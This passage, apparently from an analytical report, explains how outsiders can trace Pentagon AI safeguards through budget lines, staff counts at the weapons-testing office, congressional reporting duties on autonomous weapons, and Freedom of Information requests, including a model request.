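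Silence from the inspector general is usually about as likely when a safeguard works as when it is broken, so it is weak evidence either way. It is more informative when a report was due. If the inspector general published neither a result nor a termination notice for the AI follow-up by the end of 2028, observers could reasonably suspect that oversight had stalled, but they still wouldn't know whether DoD's AI safeguards were working.

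## Tracing money and staff

Auditors review a particular safeguard only every few years, but DoD sends Congress a budget every year and publishes the unclassified parts. Budgets and staff counts are the most regular public evidence of DoD's capacity to implement its safeguards. Both are easy to misread, because DoD often renames, merges and moves its budget lines and offices.

### Requested, enacted and actual money

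DoD's R-1 document lists the lines in its budget for research, development, test and evaluation. Each line has a code, which usually changes less often than its title. The accompanying justification books describe what each line paid for, what DoD plans to do next and, often, where it has moved work between lines.

Tracing one fiscal year's funding requires three annual budgets. That year's budget gives the amount DoD requested, the next gives the amount Congress enacted, and the one after that gives an "actual" figure. The CDAO's main line for developing and demonstrating prototypes, 0604123D8Z, shows how far the three can differ. The figures are in millions of dollars.

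| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 371.8 | 383.0 | 330.3 |
| 2026 | 9.2 | 14.1 | Due in the 2028 budget |
| 2027 | 11.2 | Due in the 2028 budget | Due in the 2029 budget |

The 2025 request comes from *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page by HigherGov, a company that compiles government budget data. The next two figures, 383.0 and 9.2, are in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025), and the rest are in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The 14.1 for 2026 includes $5 million that DoD planned to spend from a separate 2025 law.

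In 2025 the line ended with $52.7 million less than Congress had enacted. DoD can shift some money between lines during the year, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean it cut the work. A separate CDAO line for military intelligence had no enacted money for 2025 but finished the year with $10.3 million, so part of the difference may have gone there. For 2026, the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) sets the starting amounts for measuring such shifts.

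The R-1 measures obligational authority, roughly the amount DoD was able to commit, so "actual" doesn't mean cash paid out. The payments can follow years later.

Classified programs appear in the R-1 only as lump sums. These totaled $35.3 billion in 2025, about a quarter of the research budget, and DoD requested $58.7 billion for classified programs in 2027. Other lines show the amount but use a code name for the program, such as WALKOFF ($227 million requested for 2027). An outsider therefore can't rule out that DoD pays for some AI testing in a classified program, or that it has cut testing there.

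### Why the CDAO's budget seems to disappear

Funding listed under the CDAO's name in the R-1 fell almost to zero in 2026, but other lines pay for similar work, so a search for the name alone misses relevant funding. These figures are again in millions of dollars.

| Budget lines | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines with the CDAO in the title | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
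| Alpha-1 (shared AI tools and infrastructure) | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| JADC2 (sharing data between commands) | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | 0 | 387.2 | 481.8 |

The three budget lines named after the CDAO fell by 96% in a year, but they were only part of its budget. The CDAO also led the JADC2 line, according to HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, and that line was larger in 2025 than the three named lines combined. The Enterprise Platforms line first received money in 2026, and its $387.2 million is close to the $335.5 million that the named lines lost. The similar amounts suggest a transfer but don't prove one. The justification books for both years should show whether the money was moved.

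The August 2025 move to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering did not cause the drop, because DoD had already requested the lower amount in June. But the move could make later budgets appear to show a cut that did not happen. All of these codes end in D8Z, which marks lines of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Both the CDAO and the Under Secretary are part of that office, so the suffix would not reveal a transfer between them. If the Under Secretary merged the last CDAO line into a larger one, a search for the CDAO would find nothing in 2028, even if the same people were doing the same work. Observers could also miss a real change, since a line can keep its code and funding while new managers spend the money on something else. The CDAO's new name, the Super Intelligence Office, will probably make more titles disappear.

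Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned the move could sideline DoD's AI work, while Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said it let the office deliver AI faster. The 2027 request fits Mapes's account of AI in general, since funding for Alpha-1 would more than double, although $500 million of that depends on Congress passing separate legislation. Neither the request nor Mapes's statement is evidence about the office's work on safeguards.

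### Where the Responsible AI money goes missing

One small budget line, 0606135D8Z, supported the Responsible AI Division, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The division's work included the Responsible AI Toolkit, a web portal for AI assurance, and a program of adversarial tests on advanced AI models. The line received $12.4 million in 2023 and $13.0 million in 2024. The Department of War puts the 2025 figure at $8.9 million and lists nothing for 2026 or 2027.

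HigherGov's summary of the justification book describes the funding as "being consolidated and realigned", with some of the division's tools moving to other parts of the CDAO. Alpha-1 is the most likely destination. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists adopting Responsible AI and creating testing tools among that budget line's purposes, but gives no separate amount for either.

Outside observers cannot trace the money further in public records. If DoD moved the whole $8.9 million into Alpha-1, it would make up only 1.4% of that line's 2026 total, so the amount could double or fall to zero without visibly changing the total. DoD stopped funding the line that had paid for the Responsible AI Division. To show that it stopped funding Responsible AI altogether, a critic would need project-level figures from inside Alpha-1, as well as the operation and maintenance budget, a separate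 account that pays many headquarters salaries.

A zero can also understate earlier work. The same line shows zero before 2023, but DoD adopted its ethical principles in 2020, when the CDAO did not yet exist and its predecessor had a different budget.

### The 2025 order to shrink the testing office

Staff counts have similar problems. Authorized posts can be vacant, so their number may exceed the number of filled posts. Contractors usually appear in neither count, and military staff are often counted separately. The best-documented cut to any DoD safeguard shows how much these differences matter.

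The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. In a Department of Defense memo of May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel. He gave the office seven days to send layoff notices to the other civilians, put all its senior executives on leave immediately, and told contracting officers to end all contractor support within the same week. The office could ask for contractors back after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Carroll Quade, who had been in charge of Navy testing, became acting head.

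Public accounts agree that the order left 30 civilian posts, but they don't agree on how many there had been.

| Source | What it counts | Before | Size of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Times | Civilian staff | 82 | 63% |
| GAO | Authorized civilian posts | 89 | 66% |
| Office of Senator Warren | Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 76% |

The figure of 82 is from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). It is compatible with the 89 that GAO's table adds up to, since seven posts may have been vacant. The 126 is harder to explain because it comes from an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren, which cites the same GAO report. Until someone explains the difference, "about two-thirds of civilian posts" is the safest description. The office's total loss was larger because none of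 these counts includes contractors.

DoD has since reversed part of the cut. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorized civilian posts, according to GAO. This count excludes military staff, so the increase from 30 doesn't come from adding the 15 military personnel. The increase brought the office back to about half its earlier size, but some teams recovered more than others. The cybersecurity assessment team went from 10 posts to five and back up to nine, while the land weapons team went from 19 to four and then only to five.

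### Reasons for the cut and objections to it

Hegseth said in his memo that an internal study had recommended the smaller staff and that the office would keep its core legal function. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, which partly supports DoD's case. But as of May 2026, according to the letter from Congress, DoD had not supplied any analysis justifying the reorganization. According to the same letter, DoD had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, was involved in the internal review.

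Observers can check the promised saving of more than $300 million a year against the R-1. The office's total account was $348.7 million in 2025, so saving $300 million would have meant cutting it by 86%. Congress enacted $336.1 million for 2026, 4% less than in 2025. For 2027, DoD requested $112.4 million, which would save $236.3 million compared with 2025 if Congress agreed.

Part of that saving may be a transfer. The office's line for live fire testing, which examines how weapons and their crews survive real attacks, would fall from $108.1 million to $11.0 million, while a new $9.0 million line called "Live Fire Testing" would appear elsewhere in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The new line's code has the same seven digits as the old one, 0605131, but a different ending.

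Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth argue that DoD is not meeting this requirement.

Critics mainly object that the office can no longer do its job. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. GAO's later findings support this objection. The officers who follow individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well. DoD disrupted their access to test data for about two months when it stopped the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that stores the data. The officers also lost some of the secure rooms they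 need for classified work.

The officers have an interest in describing their office as overstretched, but the lost posts and the interrupted contract don't depend on their opinion. The letter, citing GAO, also says that the senior civilians whose posts DoD eliminated had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders who run weapons programs.

### What the cut means for testing AI

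Nobody has published a count of AI-enabled weapons that lost this office's oversight. GAO's tables divide staff by type of warfare and give only the total number of programs on the oversight list, so they can't show whether AI-enabled systems lost more or less oversight than others.

DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2025, called for more expertise in software integration and data analytics to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". It also recommended investment in simulated test ranges for autonomous systems. DOT&E planned to study what expertise DoD's testers lacked, to learn the effects of "recent T&E workforce reductions". These statements show that DOT&E wanted more AI expertise after the cut, but not how much it had before.

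Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, draws a stronger conclusion in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, saying the cut to the testing office "speaks for itself" and signals faster adoption of AI without rigorous checks. Khlaaf was discussing four contracts the CDAO had awarded for commercial AI models. The cut is weak evidence about those contracts because, even at full strength, the office might not have checked the models unless they were on its oversight list.

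### Departures from the CDAO

The evidence on the CDAO is much more limited. The buyout program and return-to-office order that Kane and Chaudhry describe could explain why people left its Responsible AI office in 2025. But the size of the loss is unknown, because there is no earlier headcount to compare with the three filled posts GAO reported.

Later reporting depends partly on an anonymous source, who told Vincent in November 2026 that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran Maven and that several other senior posts were unfilled. DoD did not confirm this. Even if the source is right, the vacancies date from late 2026 and may have nothing to do with the 2025 buyouts. The office's website isn't proof either, because an official's name can disappear from it while the official stays in the job.

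Vincent's article links to a possible baseline, a CDAO organization chart dated February 13, 2025, in DoD's online reading room. Comparing it with a chart from 2026 would show which posts DoD had abolished or moved. Finding out how many people left would also require lists of filled posts on both dates. For now, outsiders can say that people reportedly left the Responsible AI office in 2025, but not how many or what share of the staff.

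### Totals that nobody has

If a safeguard office grew from 10 people to 12 while the number of AI systems it covered tripled, it would have 60% fewer staff per system. Outsiders lack the reliable totals for DoD's AI staff, systems and spending that they would need to make this kind of comparison.

In December 2023, GAO reported that DoD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. DoD had described the relevant kinds of work but had not labeled the jobs in its personnel databases. GAO made three recommendations, two of which were still open at its last detailed update in September 2025. DoD had partly carried out the third, which was to make its workforce plans consistent with each other, but some plans still used broader labels such as "digital talent", which also cover many people who are not AI specialists. DoD had set itself deadlines of September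 2026 and March 2027 for the open recommendations, but said it needed more money to finish.

The number of AI systems DoD uses is also uncertain. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), DoD is exempt from the rule requiring most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI. GAO had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose cases for that audit. DoD's later total of 378 use cases may define and count AI differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that its use of AI nearly doubled.

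Budget titles don't show how much the military spends on AI in total. In 2026 the Army had three early-stage research lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in the title, totaling $68.2 million. DoD requested nothing for any of them in 2027, but the work may continue under titles that name a weapon or a mission instead.

DoD's auditors also declined to give an opinion on its accounts for fiscal year 2025, as they had every year since the first department-wide audit in 2018. Auditors do this when they can't get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts are right, so it isn't a finding that DoD misspent money or that any particular figure is wrong. It also doesn't affect what DoD requested or what Congress enacted, which are public record. But outsiders should be cautious about small differences in what DoD reports having spent. A $1 million drop in spending on AI testing might be an accounting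 error, while the $321 million gap between the CDAO prototype line's 2025 actual and its 2026 request is far too large to be one.

### What fewer staff can mean

A smaller office may be checking less, or it may have handed work to others or automated some of it, and each of these would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Less checking | Fewer approved test plans, observed trials or independent reports for the same set of programs |
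| Work moved to the components | Larger test staffs in the military services, and reports from them on the programs that the office dropped |
| Automation | Named tools that complete the same checks in less time without missing more defects |

The available evidence suggests that the testing office is doing less checking. Its oversight list grew from 237 programs in 2021 to 265 in 2024, then fell to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the reduction, so staff cuts do not explain all of it. By February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on the faster "middle tier" purchasing route, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 for more oversight of such projects.

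The remaining programs also get less attention. Before the order, the office had 265 programs and 89 civilian posts, or 3.0 programs per post. With 173 programs and the 45 civilian posts it had in January 2026, the ratio was 3.8. Automation would have to raise each person's output by 29% to give the remaining programs as much attention as before, and the 92 programs no longer on the list would still get none. This calculation counts all programs equally and leaves out military staff and contractors. Including contractors would probably show a larger decline in attention per program.

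There is little sign that the work has moved elsewhere. In his memo, Hegseth returned civilians on loan from the military departments to their home organizations but let those organizations decide whether to keep the posts. The members of Congress who wrote to him in August 2026 said the services were reducing their own testing capabilities.

Another possible destination is the developmental testing office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, works on AI. The budget line for developmental testing would fall slightly, from $36.2 million in 2025 to $35.1 million in 2027, so the department does not seem to have funded that office to take on much more work. Even a full transfer would make testing less independent, because the services and the Under Secretary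 would be judging weapons they had helped to develop or wanted to buy.

The R-1 line for test and evaluation science and technology would grow from $305 million in 2025 to $3.8 billion in 2027, which a defender of DoD could cite as evidence that it is spending far more on testing overall. Better test technology could make trials more realistic and easier to repeat, which matters for AI. But the money doesn't replace an independent office that can tell Congress a weapon has failed.

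The amount of work for observers to check may also grow quickly. DoD requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, up from $226 million in 2026, but all except $1 billion of the 2027 request depends on separate legislation.

The most useful further evidence would be a fixed list of AI-enabled programs that the office oversaw in 2024, showing who approved each program's test plan in 2026. In June 2026 the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. The members who wrote in August asked for that analysis and for the office's criteria for adding programs to its list or removing them.

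## Using reports to Congress and Freedom of Information requests

Directive 3000.09 requires some autonomous weapons to go through senior review, an extra approval by top officials. Budgets and staff counts can't show whether a particular weapon went through it, but DoD must give Congress part of that information every year and report waivers as it issues them. DoD doesn't have to make these reports public, so outsiders must request them or wait for someone in Congress to release them.

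### What DoD must report

The yearly report comes from the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. DoD had to send the first report to the congressional defense committees by December 31, 2025, and owes another each year through 2029. Each report must contain four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

- weapons that senior officials have approved for use under Directive 3000.09, with the dates;
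- weapons whose senior review DoD waived, with the dates;
- weapons under review;
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve.

The first report had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so it could go back to the original directive of 2012. Each later report covers only the time since the previous one. Anyone who obtained only the 2026 report would miss all earlier approvals.

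Even a complete set of reports would leave gaps. The original four lists need not include weapons that are exempt from senior review. None of the lists has to show which weapons DoD has deployed, although the provision's title mentions deployment. A weapon that has passed only the first review, before development, is not yet approved "for use", and DoD might list it as under review or leave it out.

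Congress added the duty to report waivers a year later, in its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. DoD must notify the same committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or a successor to it. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long DoD expects the waiver to last. This duty has no end date. It became law on December 18, 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025). Older waivers need no separate notice but should appear in the first yearly report. The provision is one of two sections numbered 130g in Title 10, so citations should include its heading.

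The 2026 act also added legal reviews to the yearly report, and exempt weapons need those reviews too. An exempt weapon should now appear in the report if it failed its legal review or the review is unfinished. An exempt weapon that passed could still be missing, because Congress did not change the list of approved weapons.

DoD must submit both the yearly reports and the waiver notices in unclassified form, although it can add a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) called the rule on unclassified reports notable for public transparency. But neither law requires publication, so an unclassified document can stay in a committee's files. No public copy of the first yearly report or of any waiver notice is known. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DoD delivered the report on time or whether it has issued any waivers since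 December 2025.

Section 122a of title 10 requires DoD to give the public, on request, most of the reports it must by law send to Congress. The exceptions include classified and proprietary information, so DoD might argue that a classified annex exempts the whole report. Even so, it takes little effort to write to DoD's legislative affairs office and ask for the unclassified part.

A committee member's office could also confirm whether DoD has changed the directive without announcing it publicly, because *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* requires DoD to notify the committees of any change.

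### What the Senate's 2026 bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act on June 10, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would put the existing review process into law and add testing criteria. It would keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and partly define it by requiring that operators have adequate data to monitor a system and be able to supervise it, intervene and take manual control.

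The draft would also create new evidence. Systems would have to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and DoD would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Investigators could use these records to check what a weapon did in the field, where public evidence is scarcest. The Arms Control Association mentions no plan to make the repository public, so outsiders might learn its contents only through audits.

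The draft would require the office that oversees realistic weapons trials to ensure that these systems work against adversaries who adapt. If Congress passed it and also accepted DoD's request to cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the office would have less capacity to carry out the stronger rule.

Most of the language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also took substantial parts from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senator Mark Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which also urges DoD to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

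The House version contains less than the Senate's, and the Arms Control Association said it was uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October. The committee's approval shows that the idea has support in both parties, but it does not bind DoD. Anyone citing these provisions as current law would first need to find them in an act that the president has signed.

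### How many senior reviews have taken place

The last public count of completed reviews of autonomous weapons is zero, and it dates from 2022. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the rules, confirmed at a conference in 2022 that no part of DoD had yet triggered the complete review process. Some readers date the count to 2023 because Breaking Defense repeated the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the review in February 2023.

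Official answers became vaguer after that. On January 30, 2023, an official told advocacy groups that DoD was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covered but that he could not discuss individual ones, according to Human Rights Watch. That August, a senior DoD expert told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but said the details were "not unclassified". This could mean that officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that they had set up the new working group and begun sorting programs. In November, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

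No later official count is public. The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2022 primer that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. The primer's March 2026 edition omits that statement and gives no count. The omission doesn't show that the researchers had learned of a review, since they may simply have been unable to support the statement any longer.

Members of Congress can ask DoD directly how many weapons it has reviewed or exempted, but they don't always do so. In June 2026, Gallego sent Hegseth six numbered questions, with answers due by June 26. They covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, civilian harm and what DoD had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He didn't ask for either number, so even full answers might not have included one.

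There is no public count of waivers for any period. The 2019 and 2022 statements were about reviews, which a weapon with a waiver would not have needed.

### Why the count could be zero

Breaking Defense pointed out that the 2019 statement could mean that no program had qualified for review, or that any that did had received a waiver. A weapon might also have been autonomous but exempt. These explanations imply very different things about DoD's safeguards.

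Plausibly, nothing qualified for review in the early years. According to Breaking Defense, even DoD's most advanced projects in early 2023, such as the Air Force's drone wingmen and the Navy's crewless ships, were still experiments that needed no review. Some officials may also have avoided proposing autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recalled that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 directive prohibited such weapons.

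How DoD describes a weapon can also affect whether senior officials review it. Tan notes that some weapons are technically able to operate fully autonomously, but doctrine and policy alone lead DoD to field them as semi-autonomous, potentially without that review.

Some weapons are exempt from review, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. The exemptions grew in 2023. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy, told Breaking Defense that the new text exempts some networked defenses even if the operator is elsewhere. Another new exemption covers weapons that target equipment to defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, warned that "almost any weapon" on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. A low number of reviews after 2023 might therefore reflect wider exemptions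 rather than fewer autonomous weapons.

Waivers are possible, but there is no public evidence of one. A program may also have gone without a required review because its managers misread or ignored the rules. The yearly reports would resolve only part of this uncertainty.

| Why there was no review | What the yearly report should show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon qualified | Nothing | Records showing that programs were semi-autonomous or still experimental |
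| The weapon was exempt | Nothing, unless its legal review is pending or failed | The program's written reasons for the exemption |
| DoD waived the review | The weapon and the date | A waiver notice, if DoD issued the waiver after December 18, 2025 |
| The program skipped the review | Probably nothing | An audit comparing fielded weapons with their paperwork |

For the years up to 2022, the most likely explanation is a mix of exemptions and projects still in the experimental phase. The autonomous weapons that DoD openly acknowledged were mostly old defensive systems. A count of zero is less plausible now. In 2023 DoD launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years, and it has since asked for far more money for autonomous warfare. These developments are a reason to ask for a new count, but they don't prove that the number has risen, because many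 of the vehicles may be unarmed or semi-autonomous.

A higher count would also be ambiguous. One weapon can pass two reviews, so five approvals could involve as few as three weapons. A rise from zero to 10 could mean that programs were following the rule more carefully, that DoD was building more autonomous weapons, or both.

### How to make a Freedom of Information request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for existing records without giving a reason. It does not apply to Congress, so a request for a report that DoD sent to a committee should go to DoD. Agencies don't have to answer questions or write new documents, so instead of asking "How many reviews have there been?", a requester should ask for "records sufficient to show the number of reviews", which a single tracking sheet could satisfy.

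DoD handles Freedom of Information requests through many separate offices. The one for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff covers the senior review, the CDAO and the Responsible AI council. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own offices, which handle requests for a program's exemption paperwork. A narrow request names the office that holds the records, the type of record and a range of dates. A request for "all records about autonomous weapons" would probably go into the slowest queue.

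The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the records, plus 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as when it has to consult other offices. The records themselves can come later, and real waits are often months or years. The government-wide backlog passed 200,000 overdue requests in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO. The typical processing times in DoD's annual Freedom of Information report are a better guide than the legal deadline. The report lists them for each DoD office, separately for simple and complex requests.

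DoD can withhold information under nine exemptions, five of which matter most here.

| Exemption | What it protects | What DoD might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Names of weapons, dates of individual reviews |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Technical data, weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Contractors' models, test data and prices |
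| 5 | Internal advice given before a decision | Draft recommendations, opinions in council minutes |
| 6 | Personal privacy | Names of junior staff |

The fifth exemption can protect a memo advising the Deputy Secretary to grant a waiver, but generally not the waiver itself, which is a final decision. DoD can withhold the advice only if it can foresee actual harm from releasing it, and it must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Marking a document "controlled unclassified information" doesn't exempt it from release, so DoD must still identify an exemption that applies.

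DoD could also refuse to confirm or deny that any records exist, which is called a Glomar response. It is more likely to do this if someone asks whether officials reviewed a particular secret drone than if someone asks for yearly totals. Officials already disclosed the total for earlier years in the 2019 and 2022 statements. That doesn't oblige DoD to disclose a later total, but it makes it harder for DoD to argue that disclosing any total would damage national security.

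A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal within DoD, which then has 20 working days to decide. An office at the National Archives offers free mediation. If the appeal fails, the requester can sue in federal court. If DoD misses its first deadline and still hasn't responded, the requester can usually sue without appealing. Judges can order DoD to release records, but they tend to defer to officials on whether information is properly classified.

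### A model request

The following text could go to the office that handles requests for the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff.

> This is a request under the Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. 552. Please provide:
>
> 1. The unclassified part of every report submitted to Congress under section 1066 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, and of every notice of a waiver under Directive 3000.09.
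> 2. Records sufficient to show, for each year since 2012, how many senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 officials began, approved, rejected and waived, and the date of each decision. If the dates are exempt, please release the yearly totals.
> 3. The dates, agendas, attendance lists and final minutes of all meetings of the Responsible AI Working Council since January 1, 2023.
> 4. Staffing tables or similar records sufficient to show the number of authorized and filled posts in the Responsible AI Division on January 1 of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and on the date of the search. Names are not needed.
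>
> Please search the office of the Under Secretary for Policy and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now called the Super Intelligence Office. Please release all non-exempt parts of each record and state the exemption for each deletion.

The four items would be better sent as separate requests, so that a long classification review of the weapons records doesn't delay the staffing tables. In a real request, the requester should also state how much they are willing to pay, or ask for a fee waiver and explain how the records would help the public understand what DoD does.

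DoD is most likely to release the staffing numbers, because they are unclassified and CDAO officials have already given GAO one such count. It is also fairly likely to release the dates and agendas of council meetings, although it will probably redact parts of the minutes as internal advice. These records would supply the baseline that GAO's audit lacks by showing when the council stopped meeting and whether the division had more than three people before 2025.

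It is harder to predict how much of the reports to Congress DoD would release. DoD had to write them in unclassified form, so the first exemption doesn't apply to the main text, but it could have put everything informative in the classified annex. DoD might release yearly totals of senior reviews, as it effectively did in 2019. It will probably withhold the dates of individual reviews, since a date could help an adversary work out which weapon officials had approved.

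A reply from DoD that it has no records can also be informative, if it searched the right office. If the policy office found no record of any senior review, that would suggest there have still been none. The same reply from the CDAO would be much weaker evidence, because the CDAO only advises on the reviews.

### What past requests have produced

Few releases of records about military AI are known, and none shows whether an autonomous weapon passed senior review. In the best-known case, EPIC, a privacy group, asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for its records in February 2019. The commission was a temporary body that advised Congress and the president on military and other security uses of AI. EPIC sued that September, and in December a federal judge ruled that the commission had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

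The released records included a May 2019 presentation on China's technology industry, which described government surveillance as an important early market for AI. The records showed what material the commission was considering as it developed its advice, but contained no evidence of how DoD tested or approved weapons. EPIC had to sue to get these records, although the commission had far fewer secrets than a weapons program.

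The CDAO's February 2025 organization chart is a more modest release but more useful for judging change, because it shows how the office was officially arranged less than a month after the change of administration. The chart is in the online reading room where DoD posts records under the Freedom of Information Act.

Requests about particular systems have been less successful. In 2019 The Intercept reported that DoD had refused to release any of about 5,000 pages on Google's work for Maven. DoD relied on a statute that protects information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That statute requires a written finding that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the risk, so a requester who gets the same answer can ask to see the finding. DoD would have had similar reasons to protect the details of a system that worked well, so the refusal is not evidence that the pages described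 broken rules.

### How AI could change the record

DoD is bringing AI into the process of deciding which records are secret. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification to begin within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of tools the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of DoD's original classification decisions, which first make information secret. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions.

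There is a good case for trying this. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's memo says that outdated procedures delay the release of important information and erode public trust. If the tools can distinguish harmless information, such as a yearly total of senior reviews, from sensitive information, such as a weapon's name, outsiders could get more records, and sooner.

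The tools could also repeat the same mistake across offices. One official may now withhold a document that another would release, and a persistent requester sometimes benefits from the difference. But if a shared reference wrongly treated all counts of senior reviews as secret, every office would withhold them. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that AI could reduce misclassification but also spread errors faster. He also warned that adversaries can piece together sensitive facts from small pieces of declassified information. DoD could use that argument to withhold review dates that are harmless individually.

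The trial is too new to explain any refusal so far. From 2027, a requester refused on classification grounds could ask which official made the decision and whether that person examined the record or accepted the software's suggestion.

DoD also uses AI to draft reports to Congress. This could help it meet deadlines it often misses. The risk is small for a plain list of weapons and dates if someone checks the draft against the original files. The risk is greater in passages that explain why DoD waived a review, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that nobody gave at the time. Committee staff can guard against this by asking for the signed waiver along with the notice. If the two give different reasons, the signed waiver is the better evidence of why the Deputy Secretary granted it.

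## Weighing official statements, company disputes and leaked documents

When DoD withholds its records, outsiders must rely on what people say about what those records contain. Officials, companies and anonymous sources made many claims about military AI in 2026, and a lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic made some DoD emails and memos public. Some of this material is strong evidence, but much of it shows only what somebody wanted others to believe.

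### How to judge a statement

How much weight a statement deserves depends on who is speaking, how they know, what they risk if it is false, and whether it serves their interests. A statement that hurts the speaker's own case deserves extra weight. For example, DoD wanted to exclude Anthropic as a security risk, but its lawyers conceded in court that the company's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

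For claims of fact, the usual order from strongest to weakest is as follows.

| Kind of statement | Risk to a speaker who lies | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn court declaration | Prosecution for perjury, and an opponent who will look for errors | Specific events the signer took part in |
| Testimony to Congress | Prosecution in many cases, even without an oath, and follow-up questions | Policy, numbers and deadlines |
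| Answer to a reporter | Embarrassment if someone disproves it | DoD's position on one point on one date |
| Speech | Very little | The speaker's priorities |

Prosecutions for perjury are rare, but people still tend to word sworn statements more carefully than unsworn ones. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote in a memo of March 2, 2026 that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this claim in a court declaration three weeks later, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told DoD at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its usage limits. That could be a serious problem for a commander in a hurry, but it is much narrower than a right to approve operations. Both statements appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's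 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

The order in the table can change when the question is what an official wants. A speech may show this better than a declaration edited by lawyers.

### A speech by Hegseth and an assurance from a commander

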